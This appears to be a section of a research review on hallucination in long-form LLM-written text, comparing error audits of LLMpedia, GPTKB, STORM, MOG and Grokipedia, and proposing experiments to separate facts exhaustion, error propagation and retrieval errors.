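Two studies disagree about whether errors become more common toward the end of texts, and the disagreement is hard to attribute to the choice of model or subject because both tested Llama-3.1-8B on WildHallucinations. The March 2026 study *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* found no systematic rise. Chakrabarti reports an error rate of 45.4% at the start and a relative rise of 91.5%, or about 42 percentage points.

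Length isn't an obvious explanation. The March study analyzed texts of up to 12 claims, and the biographies in the later study averaged only four to eight. Three differences in method seem more important:

- Chakrabarti used 48 subjects of middling difficulty and left out those on which models are almost always right or almost always wrong. Such subjects can't show much change, so including them pulls the average rise toward zero.
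- The March study removed 21% of its claims because they were vague or unclear without context, such as "He rose to international fame". If such claims are common in certain parts of a text and easier or harder than average, removing them changes the slope.
- Llama-3.1-70B labeled the claims in the March study, while Claude did so in the later one. A judge that is stricter about obscure details would find more errors wherever those details tend to appear.

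None of these differences obviously explains why one result is flat and the other rises by 42 points. Applying both sets of labels to the same texts would be worthwhile.

Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-4o gets about one fact in ten wrong. Even if its entire autocorrelation of 0.1 reflected propagation, that would add only about one percentage point to its error rate. The smaller open models get a third or more of their claims wrong, so one error has many more chances to cause another. The kind of error planted also matters. A wrong birthday affects little of the text that follows, while a wrong "yes" at the start of an answer commits the rest to a false argument. Sinha and colleagues found clear propagation in their adding task, where each total depends on the one before.

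Facts exhaustion is the best-supported explanation for the higher share of errors in longer biographies written from memory, at least up to 500 words, and error propagation probably adds a smaller, local effect. Facts exhaustion can't be the only cause, because accuracy also fell in the 2025 study that fixed the order of the five facts.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would have the model write about the same details in different orders. Researchers could list 20 details for every subject, some well known and some obscure, and have the model write several texts from each list, with one sentence per detail and a new random order each time. Harder details would then no longer tend to come last, because every detail would appear early in some texts and late in others.

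Researchers could also produce two more versions of each text by intervening as the model writes. In one, a checker would correct each false sentence before the model continues. In the other, the program would insert true sentences unrelated to the details still to come. The three explanations predict different results for these versions.

| Explanation | Obscure detail moved to the start | Earlier errors corrected | True sentences inserted |
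|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | More accurate | Later sentences more accurate | Little change |
| Long context | More accurate | Little change | Later sentences less accurate |
| Facts exhaustion | Just as unreliable | Little change | Little change |

The experiment would need to correct errors that could lead to others, such as a wrong occupation, and use texts longer than 500 words. It should also include both a strong model and a weak one, since error propagation may matter only where errors are common. Detecting a difference of one percentage point at an error rate of 10% takes about 15,000 claims in each version, or 750 texts of 20 claims each, and more if errors cluster within texts.

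## LLMpedia: an encyclopedia written from a model's memory

The length experiments covered at most a few hundred subjects, all picked by researchers. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) let models pick their own subjects and write an encyclopedia from memory. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about a million of its roughly 1.3 million articles, and two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote about 120,000 each. The rest come from smaller runs on set topics, such as ancient Babylon. The project cost about $3,000 in fees, not counting the computers that ran the open models.

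### GPTKB, the predecessor

LLMpedia grew out of GPTKB, a collection of facts extracted from a language model. According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the researchers began the first version by asking GPT-4o-mini for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush as subject–relation–object triples. They then used every named person or thing among the objects as a new subject. They stopped ten steps away from Bush, with 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. The run took 27 hours and cost $3,500. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, built a collection of similar size from the stronger GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) also tries to distinguish entities that share a name, and has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities.

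*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced GPTKB, argues that such a collection gives a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a better prompt might bring out more. The bound holds only if the triples are true. For example, if a model invents a medal for an obscure botanist, the collection gains a triple that reflects no knowledge about her.

### How one article leads to the next

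LLMpedia also starts from Vannevar Bush, and repeats the same steps for every subject:

1. The model proposes section headings that suit the subject, usually six or seven.
2. It writes an article under those headings, with links to other subjects and, where suitable, an infobox. The prompt asks for about 716 words, the average length of a Wikipedia article.
3. A program collects the links and merges different spellings, such as "U.S." and "US".
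4. The model rejects links that don't deserve their own article, such as "engineer".
5. A program looks for existing subjects with a similar meaning. If it finds one, the model decides whether the two are the same.
6. The remaining subjects join a queue.

Most of the links in GPT-5-mini's articles were repeats, and only 1.5% of the 70.2 million led to new subjects. The article on Bush led to 58 subjects and those led to 2,344 more, but about 96% of the final collection is at least four links away from his article. The three models soon began covering different subjects, and only 7.3% of the subjects in their first 120,000 articles appear in all three collections.

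None of these steps checks that a subject exists. The model judges from the name alone whether a link deserves an article, so a person it invented in one article can get their own article, spreading the error. LLMpedia's *Herriot Wolfram* looks like such a case. GPT-5-mini linked to this name from its article on the linguist Dan Jurafsky, then described Wolfram as a "multidisciplinary scholar" born around the 1970s who worked across several continents.

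The writing prompt also leaves out the article that contained the link. GPT-5-mini's article on the Egyptian king Ptolemy I linked to "Justin", presumably the Roman historian. Given only the name, the model wrote LLMpedia's *Justin* about a public figure born around the 1970s and active in North American and European politics and arts.

The length requirement probably encourages fabrication too. The model has to write about 716 words however little it knows, and the prompt gives it no way to decline. The prompt also asks for 15 to 30 different links in an article on a lesser-known subject, but for at least three to five links in every sentence, which would make 86 to 143 links if sentences averaged 25 words. LLMpedia's *Lord Hoffmann*, about a British judge, opens with stray notes by GPT-5-mini on these instructions, including "This is unworkable". Its infobox gives his name as "Igor Judge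 Hoffmann?", apparently a confusion with another judge, Igor Judge.

### The audit

*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a follow-up from September, reports a public audit of a sample of the articles, covering 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. As with FActScore, the audit splits each article into claims and compares them with evidence. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small OpenAI model, extracts up to ten claims per article and also judges them.

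A search program fetches the evidence using only the subject's name, so nothing in the article can influence what it finds. It uses the subject's Wikipedia article or, if there isn't one, up to three pages from other websites. For this purpose, Saeed and Razniewski rated 133 sites, including encyclopedias, newspapers and museums. The judge then labels each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. If an article has N claims, of which s are supported, r refuted and u unverifiable, then

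true rate = s / N

false rate = r / N

unverifiable rate = u / N

precision = s / (s + r)

The published figures are averages over articles. Precision here is the number of true claims divided by the number of true and false claims. It leaves out unverifiable claims, which FActScore counts as unsupported, so the two measures can differ greatly. In the audit of the article on Bush, 70% of the claims were true, none were false and 30% were unverifiable, so precision was 100%. An article with one true claim and nine unverifiable ones would also have a precision of 100%.

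GPT-5-mini's LLMpedia article *Vannevar Bush* wrongly gives his birthplace as Searsport, Maine, and his place of death as Arlington County, Virginia. He was born in Everett and died in Belmont, both in Massachusetts. The LLMpedia articles on Bush by DeepSeek and Llama have both places right. Either the ten claims from GPT-5-mini's article left out these places or the judge missed the errors.

### Results

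The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini. Only subjects with evidence count toward the rates.

| Sample | Subjects with evidence | True | False | Unverifiable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from Bush | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Three links | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| Six links | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |
| Random sample, checked against Wikipedia | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |
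| Subjects not on Wikipedia, checked on the web | 71.8% | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 98.3% |

The true rate falls steeply with distance from Bush, while the false rate never exceeds 2%. The first row covers only ten articles, so its 2% is about two claims.

Combining the last two rows gives a rough estimate for the whole collection. Evidence supports about 57% of the claims and contradicts about 1%. The other 42% are unverifiable or belong to articles on subjects for which the audit found no usable evidence.

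GPT-5-mini had the highest true rate of the three models. On subjects that all three had written about, it scored 88.6%, against 85.8% for DeepSeek and 79.1% for Llama. On samples from each model's own collection, the rates fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%. DeepSeek's article on Babylon also got stuck in a repetition loop, a kind of drift that these rates don't measure.

Before the main run, Saeed and Razniewski tried different settings on GPT-5-mini and checked 500 articles per setting. In some settings, the model first wrote a fact sheet containing only facts it gave a confidence score of at least 0.75. In others, it added a confidence score to every link.

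| Setting | Precision, minimal reasoning | Precision, low reasoning | Unverifiable, minimal reasoning | Unverifiable, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.7% | 90.7% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Scored links | 94.5% | 92.1% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| Fact sheet | 96.2% | 93.9% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Fact sheet and scored links | 96.3% | 95.3% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Raising the reasoning level from "minimal" to "low" lowered precision in every setting. Saeed and Razniewski suggest that longer reasoning adds speculative detail. The smallest drop could be chance, but the four-point drop in the plain setting probably isn't. The test didn't include higher reasoning levels, so it doesn't show that more reasoning always lowers precision. The main run used the plain setting with minimal reasoning because it was simpler and cheaper.

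### Missing evidence or fabrication?

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini does not make more false claims about remote subjects, and that the available evidence doesn't cover its obscure knowledge. But in the abstract of their follow-up, they concede that the evidence can't distinguish such knowledge from plausible hallucination. The concession is correct because, as in the example of Tove Aldersund, a real teaching post and a fabricated medal are both unverifiable if the source mentions neither. Biographies rarely list medals that a person didn't win, and the judge is instructed never to treat silence as refutation.

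The share of false claims in the random sample could therefore be anywhere from 1.2%, if all the unverifiable claims are true, to 31.7%, if they are all false. At six links from Bush, the range is 1% to 44%.

Saeed and Razniewski contrast the true rate of 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and argue that benchmarks make models look too accurate. This comparison shows a weakness in the model only if many of the unverifiable claims are false. If they are mostly true, GPT-5-mini's real accuracy could be as high as 98.8%, and there would be no gap to explain.

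Some unverifiable claims are true. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and neither supported nor contradicted the other six, but web pages supported five of those six. A search by subject name also misses facts that appear only in other articles, which is why FActScore rejected a correct claim about a film's director.

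The share of subjects with a Wikipedia article falls from 100% at one link to 51% at six, but this can't directly raise the unverifiable rate because the audit leaves out subjects without an article. Wikipedia's articles on remote subjects are probably also shorter, which would raise the rate. GPT-5-mini probably knows less about those subjects too, and would invent more. Comparing near and remote subjects with equally long Wikipedia articles would help to separate these two effects.

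On the shared subjects, all three models were checked against the same Wikipedia articles, yet Llama's true rate was 9.5 points lower than GPT-5-mini's. Refuted claims can explain only a small part of this gap, since precision was high for all three models. So Llama either included more true details that Wikipedia omits or fabricated more. Fabrication seems more likely, since Llama is the weaker model.

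The fact sheet result supports the same conclusion. The sheet roughly halved the unverifiable rate at minimal reasoning, so the model probably had little confidence in many of the claims that the sheet removed. This isn't proof, because a model may also have less confidence in true facts that few sources mention.

Some articles contain filler that is almost certainly fabricated. Llama's LLMpedia article *Peter Fagan*, reached from Helen Keller, opens by connecting him with Nelson Mandela, Stephen Hawking and Jane Goodall. The article *David Aldona Hopkins*, reached from Franklin Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, opens with the same sentence apart from the name. A reference work is unlikely to contradict these connections, so a judge would probably call them unverifiable. Other text is too vague to refute. GPT-5-mini's article *Alex Murphy* opens by calling him a notable figure whose activities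 "intersected with several prominent institutions", but it doesn't name any.

The audit may miss the worst fabrications because it leaves out subjects without evidence, and an invented person usually has no Wikipedia article or web pages. The follow-up includes a warning that some of LLMpedia's subjects may not exist, but the false rate can't include most invented subjects.

### Two audits with different answers

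The split between false and unverifiable claims depends heavily on how the judge works. An earlier version of the audit, from March 2026, rated 74.7% of claims in the random sample true, 9.8% false and 15.5% unverifiable. The project page, *LLMpedia*, still shows the 74.7% figure. The collection grew between the two versions and the samples differ, but the runs on set topics show the same shift. The results below are for Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, averaged over three editorial styles.

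| Model | False, earlier audit | False, later audit | Unverifiable, earlier audit | Unverifiable, later audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.9% | 0.8% | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek | 14.1% | 2.3% | 11.3% | 24.9% |
| Llama | 18.3% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 35.1% |

Between the two audits, Llama's false rate fell by about 16 points and its unverifiable rate rose by 22. The articles are probably the same, although the later audit checked fewer of them. A stricter rule against treating a claim as false just because the sources don't mention it would explain the shift. If the earlier judge did treat such claims as false, the later figures describe the evidence better, but they still don't show how many claims are false.

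### What the human check and the ten claims allow

To test the judge, one annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia (33 of each kind) and 30 based on web pages. The annotator agreed with 87.9% to 93.9% of the "supported" and "unverifiable" verdicts. This is good evidence that the judge reads its sources correctly. But the annotator saw the same evidence as the judge, so agreeing that a claim was unverifiable meant only that the evidence didn't settle it.

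The checked sample is also too small to confirm a false rate of 1.2%. Supported claims make up 68.4% of the random sample, so each of the 33 supported claims in the check represents about two percentage points, and a single false one would more than double the false rate. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's mistakes largely cancel out, because the annotator's totals for the Wikipedia claims were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. But that sample had equal numbers of each verdict, and the mistakes may not cancel where refuted claims are rare. The figures for refuted claims also conflict, because the reported agreement of 81.8% would mean 27 of 33, but the annotator called only 24 claims refuted in total.

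The ten-claim limit leaves most of each article unchecked. GPT-5-mini's articles average 885 words. If they are as dense with facts as the ChatGPT biographies of 2023, they contain about 200 facts each, and the audit checks about 5% of them. The judge selects the claims, and its instructions don't require a random sample. If it selects mostly from the opening, where models usually get the facts right, the rest of the article will be less accurate than the claims it checked.

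### How to separate the two explanations

The most direct check would be to draw a few hundred unverifiable claims at random and have people check them against archives, local newspapers, specialist books and sources in other languages. If they settled 400 claims, they could estimate the share of unverifiable claims that are false to within about five percentage points. For the random sample, they could then estimate the overall false rate to within about 1.5 points. They would have to report unsettled claims separately, since fabrications may be especially common among them.

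As an easier check, researchers could add plausible false details to articles on obscure subjects and count how many the judge refutes. If it refuted 60% of them, a measured false rate of 1.2% would suggest a real rate of about 2%. If it refuted only 5%, the real rate would be about 24%. The planted details should resemble the models' own inventions, because a wrong birth year is much easier to refute than a made-up medal.

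People can also judge claims about their own lives, which no reference work covers fully. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, and the GPT-5 family made no errors. This somewhat supports Saeed and Razniewski's reading. But he is one researcher with a public record, and a model that makes no mistakes about him could still invent a career for someone when it has no information beyond their name. Repeating the test with a few hundred little-known people, using LLMpedia's prompt and 716-word requirement, would be much more informative.

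## Grokipedia and STORM: articles written from retrieved sources

LLMpedia's models wrote without looking anything up. A retrieval system first searches for documents about the subject and adds passages from them to the prompt, so the model can state a birth date it never learned and cite a page for it. This should prevent many fabrications. But the search may find pages that contain errors or describe a different subject with the same name, and the model can still misread a good source or fill a gap from memory.

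### Biographies from web searches

Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, built an early system of this kind. It starts from a person's name and occupation and repeats four steps for each section:

1. A search engine looks for the name, the occupation and the section heading. The researchers excluded Wikipedia from the results.
2. A neural network picks the most relevant sentences, up to about 1,000 words.
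3. BART, a pretrained model, writes the section from these sentences. It can also use stored information about the previous section, which helps it avoid repetition.
4. The program cites the pages it used, and the model proposes the next heading.

Annotators compared 100 machine-written sections with the matching Wikipedia text. In the machine-written sections, 68% of the information was absent from Wikipedia's text, though not necessarily false. The cited web pages confirmed 17% of this added information, or about 12% of the total. Wikipedia's text contained the other 32%, so about 56% of the total had no support from either source.

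The share of fabrications was probably lower than that. The annotators judged whole sentences, so "born in Chicago in 1968" counted as unsupported if Wikipedia gave only the city. BART is also far smaller than current language models.

The study's findings about the evidence are less dated. Fan and Gardent checked their system's search results for the information in 250 Wikipedia sentences. About half of it was missing, and the rest was partly there but the system had not selected it. A better writing model would not have solved either problem, because it would not have received the facts.

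The shortage was worse for biographies of women. In a set of 1,527, the search results contained 24.9% of the words in the Wikipedia article, compared with 39.8% for biographies in general. The machine-written texts about women also shared less wording with Wikipedia, especially those about women in Africa. These scores don't show whether the model invented more about women.

### STORM: asking questions before writing

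STORM, a system from Stanford University, does far more research before it writes. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, describe these stages:

1. The program collects the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics. A language model uses them to choose five perspectives, and the program adds a general one. For an Olympic opening ceremony, for instance, an event planner would ask about transport and the budget.
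2. For each perspective, the model simulates a conversation of up to five rounds between a writer and an expert. It turns each of the writer's questions into web searches, drops sources that Wikipedia's guidelines treat as untrustworthy, and composes the expert's answer from the rest.
3. The model drafts an outline from memory and revises it using the conversations.
4. For each section, the program retrieves the collected pages that best match the headings, and the model writes the text with citations. It then removes repetition and adds an introduction.

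The conversations help the model find more sources because it can base new questions on earlier answers. STORM collected about 100 sources per article, but only 40 when the model had to list all its questions in advance.

Shao and colleagues tested STORM on 100 topics whose Wikipedia articles were created or heavily edited after the models' training ended. GPT-4 wrote the final texts. Those written without retrieval contained only 5.1% of the names and other entities in the human-written articles, compared with 14.1% for those written with STORM. Retrieval supplied details that the model lacked, though an article can be accurate without mentioning the same entities as Wikipedia.

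Planning also seemed to keep the text on its subject. A model judge gave STORM's articles 4.45 out of 5 for relevance and focus, but only 3.35 when the researchers removed the outline stage. The missing outline may not explain the entire drop, because the model also had to write the whole article at once from the conversations, without a separate search for each section.

### What the citations support

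Shao and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small language model, to check STORM's citations. The citations fully supported 84.8% of the sentences (citation recall), and 85.2% of the citations helped support their sentences (citation precision). The researchers found that most of the unsupported sentences contained improper inferences or inaccurate paraphrases, and that few contained outright inventions. This check measures faithfulness to the cited pages, so it can't detect a false statement copied correctly from a source.

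Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM with a simpler retrieval system on 20 topics. They preferred STORM in 26 of 40 comparisons and found its articles better organized. But they rated the two systems almost equally for verifiability, at 3.80 for STORM and 3.85 for the simpler system on a scale from 1 to 7. The editors often disagreed with each other about verifiability, so only a large difference would have been convincing.

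Editors who preferred the simpler system often did so because STORM had connected unrelated facts. Suppose one source says that Tove Aldersund, the invented botanist, taught at a school in Trondheim, and another says that the school had a famous plant collection. STORM might write that her teaching made the collection famous. The sources support both facts but not the link between them. Checkers that split a text into separate facts tend to miss such false links. These links can also cause topic drift, because they make a paragraph about the plant collection seem to belong in her biography.

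Seven of the ten editors also said the articles sounded emotional or lacked neutrality, a tone carried over from the web pages. All ten still thought STORM could help them prepare to write an article.

### Building the outline from the evidence

An outline can include a section for which the search found no sources. If the heading is "Controversies", for example, the model may invent a controversy to fill the section. STORM carries this risk because, according to *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), its sections draw on what the model learned in training as well as on the retrieved pages.

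Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation*, therefore build the outline from the evidence, using a method called Memory Organization-based Generation (MOG). Its "memory" is a store of facts taken from web pages, so MOG doesn't write from memory the way LLMpedia does.

A language model first extracts short, self-contained facts from the pages. A program groups facts with similar meanings, and the model summarizes each group and turns the summaries into headings. The program then assigns every fact m to one section:

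section for m = the heading l with the highest sim(m, l)

Here sim measures how close two texts are in meaning. Sections with many facts are split into subsections by the same process. The model writes each section from the facts assigned to it, and a final step matches every sentence with the facts that support it. For Aldersund, facts about mosses and lichens might produce a section called "Research". If the search found nothing about prizes, the article would have no "Awards" section, and the model would be less likely to invent a medal.

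Yu and colleagues compared MOG with STORM and with ordinary retrieval. They used STORM's test topics and WikiStart, a new set of topics with short Wikipedia articles that editors had marked for expansion.

| System | Recall, STORM's topics | Precision, STORM's topics | Recall, WikiStart | Precision, WikiStart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 82.3% | 70.9% | 72.7% | 63.2% |
| STORM | 77.5% | 75.7% | 67.7% | 66.5% |
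| MOG | 85.1% | 80.1% | 82.1% | 76.6% |

On STORM's topics, MOG's lead in citation recall over ordinary retrieval could be due to chance. On WikiStart, recall fell by about ten points for the other systems and three for MOG. This is consistent with empty headings causing unsupported statements, although MOG also searches differently and adds its citations after writing. STORM's recall is lower here than in the original study, but the two figures aren't comparable because a different model judged the citations.

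MOG can still introduce errors in its first step, when the model extracts facts from a page. If the model misreads the page, the finished sentence may misreport it even while matching the extracted fact.

### How Grokipedia appears to work

Grokipedia is by far the largest encyclopedia that seems to use retrieval. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with 885,279 articles written by its language model Grok. The site later grew to 5.9 million pages, according to an investigation by the website Lawfare, quoted by Masnick and Moody in *grokipedia*.

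xAI has not published its method. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reports Musk's own description, which is that programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". The published text gives some further clues. Saeed and Razniewski found an article that still contained traces of Grok calling its internal tools, which suggests that it looks things up while writing.

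*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of the original Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia. Of these, 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted the content from Wikipedia. Some articles without a notice also contained copied text, and the one on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India reproduced the error "Commissioned on 1996". The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article about Monday kept Wikipedia's information but dropped the references that supported it.

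Grok was freer in rewriting the articles without a notice. Judging by their outlines, the typical one was 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart. Across the whole site, introductions were the most similar to Wikipedia's text, and the similarity fell steadily further down the article. Triedman and Mantzarlis matched each passage with the most similar one in the Wikipedia article, so a different order of sections doesn't explain the decline. The later parts of an article therefore depend more on Grok and its other sources. They aren't necessarily wrong, but checking the introduction gives little evidence of their accuracy.

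### 1,000 articles compared with LLMpedia

Saeed and Razniewski compared the two encyclopedias on the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia subjects that Grokipedia also covers. They used the same audit as for the rest of LLMpedia, checking up to ten claims per article.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| True, checked against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| False, checked against Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
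| Unverifiable, checked against Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| True, checked on the web | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False, checked on the web | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable, checked on the web | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| Average length | 2,016 words | 7,376 words |

LLMpedia surprisingly did better despite being written from memory, even though Grokipedia's wording was about twice as similar to Wikipedia's. Most of the difference in true claims arises because more of Grokipedia's claims were unverifiable, and the difference shrinks from 6.9 percentage points to 2.9 when web pages replace Wikipedia as the evidence. Grokipedia may include more details that Wikipedia leaves out. The difference in false claims is better evidence against Grokipedia, since it is one point with either source. In 10,000 claims, about 180 would be false for Grokipedia and 80 for LLMpedia.

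Ten claims also cover much less of a longer article, with one claim for every 738 words of Grokipedia and one for every 202 words of LLMpedia. The judge's choice of claims could therefore distort Grokipedia's results more, in either direction. Claims from the introduction would make it look too accurate, while unusual details, which longer articles have more of, could make it look too inaccurate because they are harder to confirm from Wikipedia.

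The choice of subjects favored LLMpedia. People edit Wikipedia's articles on famous subjects most, and a model knows those subjects best from training. The comparison left out obscure people, with whom retrieval should help most, so it doesn't show that writing from memory is more accurate in general.

### The 32 errors in Bill Adair's biography

Adair, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, could check a whole article because it was about him. Wikipedia's article on him has 700 words and, he says, no errors. Grokipedia's "Bill Adair (journalist)" has 5,600 words and is labeled as fact-checked by Grok, but he found 32 errors in it. He classed only seven as entirely made up, including an award from Manhattan College that he never won and a statement that PolitiFact began by checking claims in the Tampa mayor's race.

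This result is roughly in line with the audit. If the article is as dense with facts as the ChatGPT biographies of 2023, it contains about 1,200 facts, and the 32 errors are 2.7% of them. Even when only around 2% of facts are false, an article can contain an error every 175 words.

Other people who checked entries on subjects they knew well had mixed results. Bray (2025), a software developer, found significant errors in every paragraph of his own entry. Savage (2026), a *New York Times* reporter, writes in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that his entry had the basic facts of his life right but contained a good deal of false material in the rest. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025), by a specialist in the subject, reports that the quotations from Tolkien, Lewis and Auden were perfectly accurate and that nothing was invented outright,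 though there were subtler mistakes. People are more likely to write about an entry if they find something wrong with it, so these cases can't show how common errors are, but they are more useful for showing how errors arise.

### Two people in one article

Grokipedia's second article on Bill Adair combines the lives of two men. According to the article, he spent 19 years in minor league baseball, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, then became a journalist, founded PolitiFact and won a Pulitzer Prize. The baseball career belongs to Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002.

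Retrieval can easily lead to this kind of error. A search for "Bill Adair" returns pages about both men, many of which use only that name. When the prompt contains passages about both, the model can combine them into a smooth account of a single life. D-FActScore was designed to catch such errors.

Saeed and Razniewski found similar cases, including an article that combined a politician with a basketball player and another that blended three men called Martin Schmidt. They looked for examples, so it is unclear how many articles have this problem. Checking a random sample of names that several people share would give an estimate.

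Fan and Gardent included the person's occupation in every search partly to avoid confusing people who share a name. Adding it to the name raised their word-overlap score only from 19.6 to 19.8, while adding the section heading raised it to 21.4. But the score is an average over many people, so it could easily hide a large benefit for the few with a well-known namesake. Occupation doesn't always help, though, because two people can share both a name and a job.

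The Journal's *Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia pushes racist conspiracy theories* reports that Grokipedia misidentified the alleged attacker in a 2023 stabbing in Dublin, a kind of error that can do serious harm. The mistake could have come from confusing two people, relying on a bad source or inventing a name.

### Misread, weak and outdated sources

Caulfield, who writes about checking facts online, uses Grokipedia to argue that people should stop assuming every AI error is a hallucination. A model may instead copy a false statement from a web page, and fixing that requires better assessment of sources. If a model invents an award, the fix is to supply better evidence or allow it to leave the award out.

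A third problem is that the model may misread a source. If a source says that a committee considered Aldersund for a medal, the article may say that she won it, and the citation will still look relevant. The entry on alliterative verse fits this pattern, because Grok could copy lines of poetry exactly but made mistakes when it had to describe the subject in its own words.

Weak sources are common on Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found at least one source blacklisted by Wikipedia's editors in 11.7% of the Grokipedia articles without a Wikipedia notice, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Ratings by outside experts also showed that Grokipedia's sources were of lower quality. The expert ratings leave out most of the cited sites, and a poor site can still be right about a birth date, so these figures measure the risk of errors rather than their number.

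Grokipedia sometimes cites Grok itself. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to Grok chatbot conversations that users had shared. In the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, one statement about his time as prime minister cites a conversation that began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described its answer as partly speculative. A fabricated claim could spread in the same way, from a chatbot's answer to a web page and then into an encyclopedia article with a citation.

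In his review *Grokipedia*, Wikipedia co-founder Sanger also traces several errors to bad sources. He notes that Grokipedia lacks the judgment to question a source when others contradict it, and suggests that it list uncertain points and ask people who know the subject.

A good source can also be out of date. In *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, Harrison reports that Grokipedia listed an old job for Steven Pruitt, the most prolific editor of the English Wikipedia, because he hadn't updated his LinkedIn profile since leaving it more than a year earlier. Grokipedia can also fall behind its sources. The Lawfare investigation found that it had largely stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026. It still hadn't added SpaceX's stock market launch of 12 June, although several users had asked for it. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

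Even a successful correction can depend on a weak source. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), Savage describes a passage that accused him of quoting selectively in a story involving a plea agreement. The accusation was false because the agreement did not yet exist at the time. Grok correctly approved the passage's deletion after a user supplied a government press release and Savage's own blog post. But a system that accepts blog posts as evidence about the people who wrote them could also remove true statements that those people dislike.

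### Padding

The 5,600-word biography of Adair explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gives his academic title four times. A writer for Prospect, a British magazine, also found that the entry on him was almost five times as long as Wikipedia's. Repeated facts, like other true filler, lower the measured error rate without removing any errors, so an audit should count each distinct fact once.

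Other padding adds new errors. When the best sources run out, which is a form of facts exhaustion, a model writing a longer article has to use weaker pages, stretch what it has or draw on its memory.

Length has some benefits. Adair thinks Wikipedia's article on him gives too much space to trivial events and lacks any criticism of his work. He also thinks Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites. But it is difficult to know when an article is long enough. MOG adjusts the depth of each section to the number of facts it has found, which should limit padding. Even so, its articles on WikiStart topics averaged 2,049 words, compared with 249 for Wikipedia's.
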